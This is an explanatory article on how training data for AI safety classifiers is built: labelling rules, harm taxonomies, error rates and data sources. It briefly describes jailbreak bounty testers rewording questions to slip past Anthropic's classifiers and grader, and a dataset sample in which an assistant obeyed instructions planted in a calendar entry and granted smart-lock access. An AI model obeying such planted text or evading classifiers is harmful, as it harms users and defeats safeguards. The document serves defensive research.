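# Training datasets for AI safety classifiers: labelled prompts and conversations

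## What is a safety classifier, and what is it trained on?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness. The text may be what people ask an AI system (the guarded model), what the system answers, or both. The operator uses the score to block an exchange, pass it to a stricter check or log it. Researchers also call the classifier a guardrail model or a guardian model. Many recent classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the guarded model, that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

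The classifier is separate from the training that teaches the guarded model to refuse requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the company's preparations for releasing its Astra model, describes layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse afterwards.

### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier receives the user's message, often with the earlier conversation, and can stop a plainly harmful request before the guarded model starts to answer. Because it has no access to the answer, it gives an ambiguous question the same score whether the model would give a textbook summary or dangerous detail.

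An output classifier scores the response as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. The timing of a block can affect what the customer pays. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges for the input and the text already streamed when it blocks a request midstream, according to its support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When it blocks a request before any output, it charges nothing, except in three categories where its classifiers make the fewest false alarms.

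An output classifier that receives only the response will miss answers whose meaning depends on the question, such as answers in coded wording. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's remedy, an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and response together after each new batch of tokens (word fragments). Testers tried to break two systems that guarded Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was roughly half as high, but it is based on only two findings, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

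Cascades save compute by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only what it flags to a more compute-intensive one. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Their production system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activations as input. The model already computes these numbers while generating text, so the probe adds almost no compute.

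A check that runs after the response is complete can use the whole exchange. It can't hold back text already shown to the user, but the operator can still log the exchange or act on the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists several consequences of a flag: adding instructions that steer the model's response, stopping the response entirely in a narrow set of cases, issuing warnings, and closing the account.

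Later review can cover many conversations at once. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find misuse that appears only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. Reviewing conversations together can also correct a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A later review of several flagged conversations together showed that these were harmless discussions of the news.

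### One training record

The training data behind a classifier is a long list of records. An invented one about fraud might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a text message that looks as if it comes from my neighbour's bank and asks for her card number. |
| Response | I can't help with a message that poses as a bank. If you have received one like that, I can help you report it. |
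| Harm label, prompt | Harmful |
| Harm label, response | Harmless |
| Category | Fraud/Deception |
| Severity | Moderate: one intended victim |
| Source | Written by an annotator |
| Refusal flag | Yes |

A prompt-level label is a judgement on one user message read alone. Here it is "harmful", since the user wants to impersonate a bank. A response-level label is a judgement on the model's answer, which is "harmless" here because the model refused. An exchange-level label covers the message and the answer together. Since their labels differ in this record, the labelling policy, the written rules for annotators, has to specify which one determines the label for the exchange.

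*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case in a dataset of 34,248 samples from the chip company NVIDIA, about half of them standalone prompts and half prompts with responses. Human annotators gave each sample one verdict, which the team then split into separate labels for the prompt and the response. The prompt inherited the verdict. If the verdict was "safe", so did the response. If it was "unsafe", the response might still be a refusal, so three language models voted on the response separately. This procedure would give the fraud record the labels in the table. However, it would also label an innocent prompt "unsafe" if the prompt drew a harmful answer.

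Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange as a whole, with 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for refusal and 0 otherwise. The label doesn't mark where in the text the harm begins.

A conversation-level label is a judgement on a whole sequence of messages and responses. Suppose the same user had first asked how banks word their alerts, and later asked for a polite text to an elderly neighbour. An annotator would probably label each message harmless on its own, but might label the conversation harmful after reading all of it. Ghosh and colleagues call their annotation "conversation-level", but their samples contain at most one prompt and one response, so their labels are exchange-level in the sense used above.

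The remaining fields have practical uses. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a category lets the operator tell the user why something was blocked. Severity separates a derogatory stereotype from a call for violence against the same group. The source shows a developer whether the text came from real users, a hired writer or a model. The refusal flag separates responses that are harmless because the model declined from those that are harmless because nobody asked for anything harmful.

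Few datasets have every field. ToxicChat (2023), a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, has a yes-or-no label for harm and another for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. BeaverTails (2023) sorts its examples into 14 harm categories. WildGuardMix (2024) labels prompts and responses separately, but descriptions of its harm labels conflict. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) write in *DynaGuard* that it has fine-grained harm categories, while Ghosh and colleagues write that its training portion has only a yes-or-no label.

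Developers usually use such records for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For a classifier, these pairs are texts and their labels. SFT can also train the guarded model on prompts paired with good responses, so the refusal in the fraud record could be used for that too.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically returns a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the text. A harmful item above the threshold is a true positive and a harmless one is a false positive. A harmful item below it is a false negative, or miss. Two ratios summarise the result:

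- true-positive rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent text. To compare the two systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold based on innocent text, setting it so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

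A safety classifier needs a very low false-positive rate because harmful requests are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's moderation tool, reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, or 400 in a million. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag 380 of those 400, along with about 5,000 harmless prompts, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would cut the false flags to about 500, and about 43% of flags would be correct.

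Over-refusal means declining legitimate requests. A classifier's false positives cause it when flagged requests are blocked, and the guarded model can add to it by refusing too readily. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content sought. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first-generation system cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on live traffic. Attacks on the newer system exposed one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but this figure isn't an attack success rate and can't be compared with the 4.4%.

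### Two families of harm

Developers tend to handle trust-and-safety domains differently from catastrophic-risk domains. Trust-and-safety domains cover harms that online platforms have long dealt with, such as harassment, fraud, self-harm content and child sexual exploitation. Catastrophic-risk domains are those where misuse could cause mass harm, chiefly CBRN weapons and serious cyberattack.

Trust-and-safety material is uncommon but measurable in traffic to an AI system. In a random sample of OpenAI's production data, Markov and colleagues found sexual content in 1.49% of items, harassment in 0.55% and hateful threats in 0.03%. Equivalent figures for real attempts at weapons work are hard to find. They are presumably much lower, so a developer can hardly expect to collect a training set from real traffic alone.

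Some kinds of harm also take more expertise to label than others. Most adults can recognise a threat or a scam, even if they disagree about borderline cases, but biology is harder. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An annotator without training in biology could easily label a question about that work harmful, or label a dangerous question harmless because it resembled one about captopril.

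Some misses also do far more harm than others. An insult that slips past a classifier hurts somebody, but one successful request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. For this reason, Anthropic accepted many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August 2026, it announced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for research and weapons, still go to the less capable model.

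The division is rough. Child sexual exploitation has historically belonged to trust and safety, but hardly anyone would tolerate a single miss. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes dedicated tools for it, including a specialist classifier from the organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Self-harm needs a different kind of expertise. Anthropic consults ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, because a flat refusal can be the wrong response to a person in distress.

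### From comment moderation to chat datasets

Training data for safety classifiers grew out of the moderation of online comments. Researchers collected abusive posts, mostly from Twitter, and Jigsaw, a Google unit, published labelled toxic comments and ran the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. When Markov and colleagues built a classifier for OpenAI's traffic in 2022, they found that such data worked poorly for this purpose, probably because prompts to a language model are much longer than tweets and often contain worked examples. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.621 after the team added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic.

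Datasets made for chat came from a second line of work. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues tried to make dialogue systems safer by asking crowdworkers to write offensive messages that an offensive-language classifier would mark as safe, then retraining the classifier on those messages. In 2022, Anthropic released a large set of red-teaming conversations, in which testers deliberately tried to make a model fail. *SafetyPrompts*, a systematic review published in 2025 by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, covers 144 datasets up to a cutoff of 17 December 2024: 9 from 2018 to 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. It includes text datasets in any language that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, that fit a prompt format, and that explicitly concern some aspect of language-model safety, from social bias to jailbreaks. The reviewers found the datasets through public suggestions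 and the reference lists of papers they had already found.

Only a small part of that growth supplies training data for classifiers. Developers made 112 of the 144 datasets solely to test models. The review puts chat moderation datasets, such as ToxicChat, in a miscellaneous group of ten that also includes prompts from public hacking competitions. English is the only language in 113 of the 144. The count also excludes data that companies haven't released, including the training data for Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma classifiers.

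## How is harm divided into categories and labelling rules?

The labelling policy defines what "harmful" means in each of these datasets. Developers usually start from a broad prohibition, such as "no self-harm content". Two careful annotators could disagree about whether that covers a memoir of recovery or a message from someone in distress. The policy has to be specific enough that both choose the same label.

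### From a prohibition to a rule

A labelling rule needs to specify which kinds of text it covers and whether it applies to the user's message, the model's answer or both. It also needs definitions, a list of permitted cases, and instructions for labelling text that fits two categories or none. It may include severity levels as well.

Ghosh and colleagues publish the policy behind Aegis 2.0, their NVIDIA dataset. For each main category, the policy lists what a text should not contain and what it can contain. For example, it prohibits help with planning violence but permits discussion of violent events in history. Without the permitted list, annotators would tend to label by topic, and a classifier trained on their labels would flag harmless text such as history homework.

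Definitions can easily be too broad. The rule on controlled and regulated substances, for example, includes alcohol and tobacco and prohibits helping people consume them, so a cocktail recipe is a violation under a literal reading.

When the choice of category is unclear, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to choose the smallest set of categories that fits and to judge the whole text rather than single words. Harmful text that fits no category goes under "Other", with a description in the annotator's own words. Annotators label text "Needs Caution" when they can't confidently call it harmful or harmless. Ghosh and colleagues also tell annotators to consider whether the text makes them uncomfortable. This instruction is much vaguer than the others, since discomfort will differ from person to person and a reviewer could hardly check it.

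Aegis 2.0 has no severity scale. The taxonomy that Markov and colleagues used for OpenAI has a rough one, since its categories separate threatening hate from other hate and graphic violence from other violence. A scale for self-harm might put romanticised portrayals at the bottom, encouragement above them, and information about methods given to someone at risk at the top. An operator could then log content at the lowest level and interrupt conversations that reach the highest.

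A policy in this form can also serve as a constitution, a plain-language document that a model uses to generate training examples. Anthropic has done this for chemical weapons.

### A self-harm rule in three cases

Under the Aegis 2.0 rule, a text must not encourage or romanticise self-harm, give information about methods, or contain a confession or statement of intent. It can give general information, such as statistics. People who express or imply a wish to harm themselves should receive information about suitable health resources, and no other information or advice. The following cases are invented.

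A student asks why suicide rates differ between age groups, and the model answers with statistics and some explanation. The subject is sensitive but on the permitted list, so the prompt and response are both labelled safe.

Suppose a woman writes that she has started hurting herself again and asks how to tell her sister. Her prompt counts as unsafe because it contains a confession, although she has done nothing wrong and needs an answer. The label is useful here only if the operator treats it as a reason to respond with care rather than to block her. If the model gives her a crisis line and then suggests a way to start the conversation, the suggestion breaks the rule as written because it goes beyond health resources. Most people would probably call it a good answer. Annotators who follow the text will disagree with those who follow common sense, and the developer has to change the rule to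 fix that, because more training for the annotators won't.

**A novelist asks for a scene in which a family learns of a son's suicide.** The rule doesn't mention fiction. If the scene describes no method and doesn't make the death attractive, "safe" is the better label. A request for realistic detail about how he died would fall under the ban on methods, whatever the novelist's purpose.

### A dual-use rule in three cases

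Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Developers face this problem with chemical weapons and, in a milder form, with controlled substances. The Aegis 2.0 rule on controlled substances prohibits helping people traffic or use them, or make them where that is illegal. A text can still describe their composition and effects. It can also describe how people make them, but not in enough detail to serve as step-by-step instructions.

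**A nursing student asks why some painkillers are more addictive than others.** This concerns composition and effects, so it is safe.

Suppose a journalist asks a model how illegal laboratories have changed the drug trade. The labelling rules permit a general account but not a working procedure. The prompt doesn't determine which the model will produce, so a label based on the prompt alone would be a guess. An annotator who labels the whole exchange still has to decide how much detail amounts to step-by-step instructions.

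Suppose a user who says she is a licensed researcher asks how to prepare a controlled compound. The prohibition applies only where making the compound is illegal, and a licence could make it legal. But the permission never covers step-by-step instructions, so a request for them may be neither prohibited nor permitted. The annotator also can't check the licence. One possible tie-break is to ignore claims about identity whenever the answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This would frustrate real researchers, which a developer might accept for a nerve agent but not for a mild sedative.

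Users can easily invent a purpose for a request, so a dual-use rule has to rely mostly on how much practical help the answer gives and how bad its worst use could be.

### Three taxonomies

Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories and 9 finer risks. The finer risks, which include fraud, malware and manipulation, came from descriptions annotators wrote under "Other". Ghosh and colleagues describe the 14 categories of BeaverTails as broadly aligned with their own. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined samples from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, into a benchmark called GuardZoo. Merging overlapping categories left 19, and then merging those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, left 15.

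The table matches some of the categories in Aegis 2.0 and GuardZoo by name.

| Area | Aegis 2.0 | GuardZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, weapons and drugs | Violence; Guns/Illegal Weapons; Controlled/Regulated Substances | Physical Harm, Weapons, & Drugs |
| Hate and harassment | Hate/Identity Hate; Harassment | Hate Speech, Discrimination, & Harassment |
| Self-harm | Suicide and Self Harm | Self-Harm; Mental Health Crisis |
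| Harm to children | Sexual (minor) | Child Abuse |
| Computer misuse | Malware (finer risk) | Cyberattack |
| Fraud | Fraud/Deception (finer risk) | No category of its own |
| Swearing | Profanity | No category of its own |
| Actions by AI agents | No category of its own | Agent Safety |

The last row reflects newer uses of AI. An agent that deletes a user's email without permission has produced no offensive or dangerous text, so a taxonomy of harmful content has no obvious category for this action.

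More categories don't reliably make a classifier better at the basic decision between safe and unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples with a short and a long list of categories. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, where 1 is perfect. The long list raised average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803, but after they added examples of refusals to the training data, the short list was slightly ahead, at 0.813 against 0.808. Putting the full rules into the classifier's instructions didn't consistently help either, and each pass through the training data took an hour instead of 12 minutes. They suspect that the underlying model already had enough information about each hazard to work from its name. The rules still affected the labels, because the annotators worked from them.

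### What is lost when labels are translated

Anyone who combines datasets has to map one set of labels onto another, and mapping a finer taxonomy onto a coarser one loses distinctions. For example, once GuardZoo's combined label replaces the three Aegis 2.0 labels for violence, weapons and drugs, a developer can pick out the drug questions only by going back to the original data.

Mapping in the other direction requires guesswork. To compare their classifier's predictions with OpenAI's labels, Ghosh and colleagues accepted several Aegis 2.0 categories as matches for most of OpenAI's. For a text that OpenAI had labelled "violence", they accepted violence, criminal planning or weapons. They also accepted "profanity" as a match for sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence. The classifier scored 92%, but this figure doesn't measure how well it distinguishes sexual text from mere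 swearing.

A dataset with only yes-or-no labels, such as ToxicChat, has no categories to map onto those of another dataset. Two datasets can also use the same category name but permit different cases. For example, "drugs" may cover a question about wine in one and not in the other. A table that matches categories by name would not show this difference.

Mo and colleagues concluded that direct mapping would introduce mismatches and noise, and they relabelled all 32,460 samples. They also allowed several labels per sample, and 35% of the unsafe ones needed more than one. In one sample, an AI assistant followed instructions planted in a calendar entry and gave someone permanent access to a smart lock. This sample has labels for agent safety, cyberattack and unethical behaviour.

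A classifier trained on one taxonomy can do poorly at naming the categories of another. Without further training, Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B made the right safe-or-unsafe decision for 70% of GuardZoo samples, but its F1 for naming the categories was only 14 out of 100. Training on GuardZoo raised that F1 to 70, but it dropped to 46 on samples from two source datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. Those samples had labels from the same taxonomy and relabelling process, so mismatched category names can't explain the drop, but the texts themselves differed between sources.

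### Topic, intent and the borderline

Labelling by topic is easiest because annotators can usually agree on whether a text is about, say, explosives. But a mining engineer's question and a bomber's would then get the same label. Intent is closer to what a developer wants to know, but annotators have to infer it from what the user wrote.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage system for biology and self-harm. The first stage picks out text on the subject, and a reasoning model then judges that text against a detailed taxonomy. The topic labels for the first stage can be broad, because the reasoning model checks any harmless text that the first stage passes on.

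Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, label intent as well as harm. Their dataset, built at the Chinese company Ant Group, has 811,897 examples, each with an intent label, a risk category and a safety label. They train the classifier to produce the three in that order. Labelling intent could help with innocent requests about alarming subjects. "Normal" means benign intent or a safe response, "risky" means unsafe content without an attack technique, and "attack" means an unsafe prompt that uses a jailbreak or similar technique. However, none of the labels records why the user wants the information, which was the difficulty with the licensed researcher.

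A developer also has to choose whether to use two labels or more. Two labels are quick to assign and easy to turn into a decision to block. But a mild insult and a credible death threat then get the same label, and annotators have to choose a label even when they have no good basis for the choice. A third label for doubtful cases keeps them out of the other two groups.

Human annotators for Aegis 2.0 could label a sample "Needs Caution" instead of safe or unsafe, and this was the majority verdict on 3,840 of 29,048 samples, or about 13%. A deployed classifier must still either flag a text or let it through, so its developers have to decide how to count these samples. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe when they trained their own classifier. They suggest that a gaming company might do the same because its users tolerate dark humour, while a company that sells to businesses might count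 them as unsafe. Either company could use the existing labels without paying for new annotation.

Liu and colleagues use disagreement among a language model's labels to identify borderline examples. The model relabels each example taken from an existing dataset. If its safety label matches the original, the example stays unchanged. Otherwise, the model labels the example three more times. If all three new labels agree, a human expert confirms or rejects the change. If they split two to one, the example is labelled "borderline".

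This is an easy way to find doubtful cases at scale, but the votes come from a single model. A split vote shows that the model labels the text inconsistently, but the text itself may not be ambiguous. The method also misses every ambiguous example where the model's first label matched the original. Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final data, but Liu and colleagues chose roughly that share when they balanced the dataset, so it can't be used to estimate how often real cases are unclear.

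### Policies supplied at run time

Most classifiers learn one fixed taxonomy. OpenAI points out that such a classifier infers the policy's boundaries from examples that people labelled under it, without being given the policy itself. When the operator changes the policy, the classifier needs retraining.

A classifier can instead be given the policy as text, along with each item to check. Hoover and colleagues designed DynaGuard to work this way. They cite a case in which Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard taxonomy of harm covers refunds, but an airline could include a rule about them in its policy.

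Hoover and colleagues tested classifiers on 543 conversations, each with its own policy. LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, which have fixed taxonomies, scored F1s of 13 and 21 out of 100. DynaGuard's largest version scored 73, slightly above the 70 of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The policies mostly concern risks to a business, which the older classifiers were never built to detect, so the gap is evidence of how well the classifiers adapt to new rules. On six ordinary safety benchmarks, DynaGuard averaged 81 and WildGuard 80.

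A classifier that reads policies needs training data with varied policies. If every policy in training prohibited the same things, the classifier could score well while ignoring the policy. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies, usually with only a few rules each. Language models then wrote conversations that followed or broke the policies. GPT-4o labelled each conversation by checking it against one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably than whole policies. DynaGuard, the classifier trained on this data, had to learn the harder task of checking all the rules together.

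The team also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, on mixtures of existing safety datasets and this data, which is called DynaBench. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training data | WildGuard test (harm) | DynaBench test (new policies) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice as many labelled examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

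Training on examples of harm did little to help the model follow unfamiliar policies. Training on policies helped it detect harm, even though DynaBench contains no harm taxonomy, but it still did much worse than a model trained directly on harm. Developers who want both abilities apparently need both kinds of data, and have to accept a somewhat lower score on each test than specialised training gives.

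Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. They added 1,080 conversations to the training data in which a chatbot was told to stay on a given subject. The classifier's F1 on medical advice, a category absent from its training, rose from 0.895 to 0.941, and its F1 on legal advice rose from 0.875 to 0.890.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two classifiers that read a policy and label content under it, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They follow the design of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. Each training item therefore needs a policy, a text and an expert's judgement of that text under that policy.

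OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models label a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low partly because one wrong label makes the whole item wrong. If errors were independent, a classifier with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would get all five right 47% of the time. The test set is OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't check how hard it is.

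OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. The approach looks most useful for a new kind of harm, where a developer can write a rule within a day but doesn't yet have the examples, while a conventional classifier is probably better for a stable category with plenty of data.

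### Whose values?

A common objection is that a taxonomy makes one organisation's values look like a technical standard, and the published policies give this some support. Ghosh and colleagues separated harassment from hate to match NVIDIA's organisational values. Their list of protected characteristics, which includes being over 40, military service and genetic information, closely resembles the one in US employment law. All twelve annotators lived in the United States, and the team accepts that cultural background may have influenced labels in ambiguous cases. Politics is an even clearer example, since GuardZoo has an unsafe category for controversial topics and politics, and DT-Guard has one for politically sensitive content. A developer who trains on either dataset adopts its judgement about political speech, perhaps without noticing.

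Aegis 2.0 and GuardZoo both cover self-harm, hate and the abuse of children, and few operators would want to leave these out. There is probably little disagreement about the central cases in each category, but there is more about profanity, political argument and the exact point at which criticism of a group becomes hate.

OpenAI lets each developer write the policy. This moves the choice closer to the people it affects, and a medical service can permit anatomical language that a children's game would block. But the values of the classifier's maker still influence the results, because the model learned to interpret policies from particular experts. Their sense of words such as "encourage" or "detailed" will affect how it applies someone else's policy.

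Publishing the rules is a more modest but useful remedy. Anyone can find the clause in Aegis 2.0 that would penalise a model for suggesting how to tell a sister about self-harm, and can remove it or relabel the affected examples. A developer using a dataset with yes-or-no labels and no published policy could train on the same mistake without being able to trace it.

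## Where do the example prompts and responses come from?

Developers get example prompts and responses from testers who try to make a model misbehave, logs of real conversations, datasets that other people have published, and language models prompted to write examples. Most training sets combine several of these sources.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
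| Red teamers | Human wording, invented motives | Whatever testers think of or are paid for | High per example | Blunt, provocative requests |
| Logged conversations | High | Good for common harms, poor for rare ones | Cheap to record, expensive to clean and label | One service's users at one time |
| Recycled datasets | Same as the original | Same as the original | Very low | Old flaws, overlap with test sets |
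| Model-generated text | Usually the lowest | Whatever the developer specifies | Low | Uniform style, the generator's mistakes |

### Prompts written by red teamers

Red teamers write in their own words, and good ones think of requests that a developer would miss. But they are acting, and someone playing a stalker will probably ask more bluntly than a real one would. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew on the red-team questions that Anthropic released in 2022, which they describe as deliberately provocative and deceptive. The questions average about 14 words, even though the team added context to some of the shortest.

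Skilled testers are also expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first-generation system, describes a programme that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten questions about CBRN weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $840 per report. The programme was meant to test a classifier rather than to collect training data, but it gives some idea of the price of skilled testing.

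Payment also influences what testers write. Many of the most successful reports in that programme mainly exploited the automatic grading. Testers reworded questions until they sounded innocent, or got very long answers that happened to include many of the grader's key terms. A developer who trained on those reports would get more examples of how to earn a bounty than of how someone would seek real help with a weapon.

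### Logged conversations

Logs contain what people actually type. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a random sample of the opening messages sent to the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The finished dataset has 10,166 examples, more than 99% of them in English. About 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts.

A toxicity rate of 7.1% gives only about 720 toxic examples. To find 10,000 at the same rate, a developer would have to search about 140,000 messages. Lin and colleagues saved about 60% of the labelling work by using the Perspective API to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless. In a trial, this filter missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. The four researchers labelled the rest themselves rather than show crowdworkers messages that could contain personal information.

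The effort produced much better training data for this kind of text. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on ToxicChat and on six older toxicity datasets, then tested each version on the half of ToxicChat not used for training. Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72 out of 100. The best older dataset, which contains abuse aimed at chatbots, gave 52, and all six combined gave 43. People on social media tend to state their views directly, while chatbot users often phrase a harmful request as a friendly question or instruction. Some of the advantage would probably disappear on another chatbot, since the training and test halves came from the same service and the same two weeks.

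Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a larger log, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyses WildChat, counts 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, 478,498 of them in English. Another larger log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has about a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models but has less information about its users than WildChat.

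No chat log represents users in general, because each service attracts different people. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbot platforms, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. WildChat's users wanted a free chatbot and didn't mind researchers reading their messages. The lack of privacy may have put off people with serious secrets.

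The quality of a log can also change over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and user addresses in the later part of WildChat-4.8M, an extended version of the collection. The paper excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this activity, which it describes as non-conversational. Training a classifier on the whole collection would teach it that such traffic is normal human use.

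### The make-up of three public datasets

BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 combine these sources in different ways. Developers can download all three, and several later classifiers depend on them.

| | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 99,734 distinct exchanges with 333,963 annotations | 86,759 training items; 1,725 test exchanges | 34,248 samples |
| Form | Prompts with responses | 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 with responses (training) | 16,880 prompts alone and 17,368 with responses |
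| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly red teamers | Mostly language models, chiefly GPT-4; also annotators and real users | Authors of four earlier public collections |
| Which models answered | Alpaca-7B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several small open models | Mistral-7B; Gemma-2-27B for 5,200 refusals |

The figure usually given for the size of BeaverTails, 333,963, is its number of annotations. Each distinct exchange has 3.34 annotations on average, and the exchanges come from only 16,851 prompts, with about six responses to each. Training on BeaverTails may therefore improve a classifier's ability to judge responses more than its ability to recognise new prompts.

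Those answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, which Ji and colleagues ran at a high randomness setting to make the answers more varied. The answers in the first release average 61 words, which is much shorter than a typical answer from a current model. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's preference data, also uses an automatic classifier to estimate that 19% of the BeaverTails conversations labelled harmless contain unhelpful answers. Evasive answers are easy examples of harmlessness, but a safety classifier more urgently needs harmless answers that are detailed and useful, because these look most like the harmful ones.

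Language models wrote the prompts for about 87% of the training items in WildGuardMix, annotators wrote 11%, and real users wrote 2%, according to the source counts in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). The team generated harmful prompts in 13 categories but didn't train their classifier to name the category, which may explain why descriptions of the dataset's labels conflict.

For much of the data, the team instructed a group of models to write both a compliant response and a refusal for each prompt. The classifier therefore gets the same question with a harmful answer and with a refusal, and has to use the response to tell the two cases apart. The team also trained an early version of the classifier, looked at the responses it mislabelled, and had GPT-4 write more like them. Most were answers that did what the user asked but included warnings, which the early version tended to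 mislabel as refusals.

Aegis 2.0 takes its prompts from Anthropic's preference data, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and two sets built for safety testing. Ghosh and colleagues write that their potentially harmful prompts come from real-world interactions, unlike those in datasets with synthetic prompts. This overstates the case, since one of the four collections is called AI-Assisted Red-Teaming and much of the rest comes from people who were testing a model.

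In Aegis 2.0, Mistral-7B complied with many harmful requests, which left too few refusals, so the team generated 5,200 with Gemma-2-27B. They gave it strategies such as offering a different kind of help or explaining the consequences. Because a single model wrote these refusals, a classifier could learn to treat Gemma's writing style as a sign of safety. It would then do well on the dataset's own test set and worse on refusals from other models. WildGuardMix has less of this problem because its models wrote both refusals and harmful answers.

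### Recycling

BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 all draw on the human-written conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Hoover and colleagues took 40,000 of DynaGuard's 80,000 supervised training samples from BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, rewriting the labels as simple policies. A tester's question from 2022 could therefore appear in all three datasets that draw on Anthropic's release, and in DynaGuard as well.

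Newer work still reuses existing prompts and responses. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) train a small, fast classifier on WildGuardMix. They used GPT-4.1 to add labels for harm category and jailbreak type, but the underlying texts are from 2024 or earlier.

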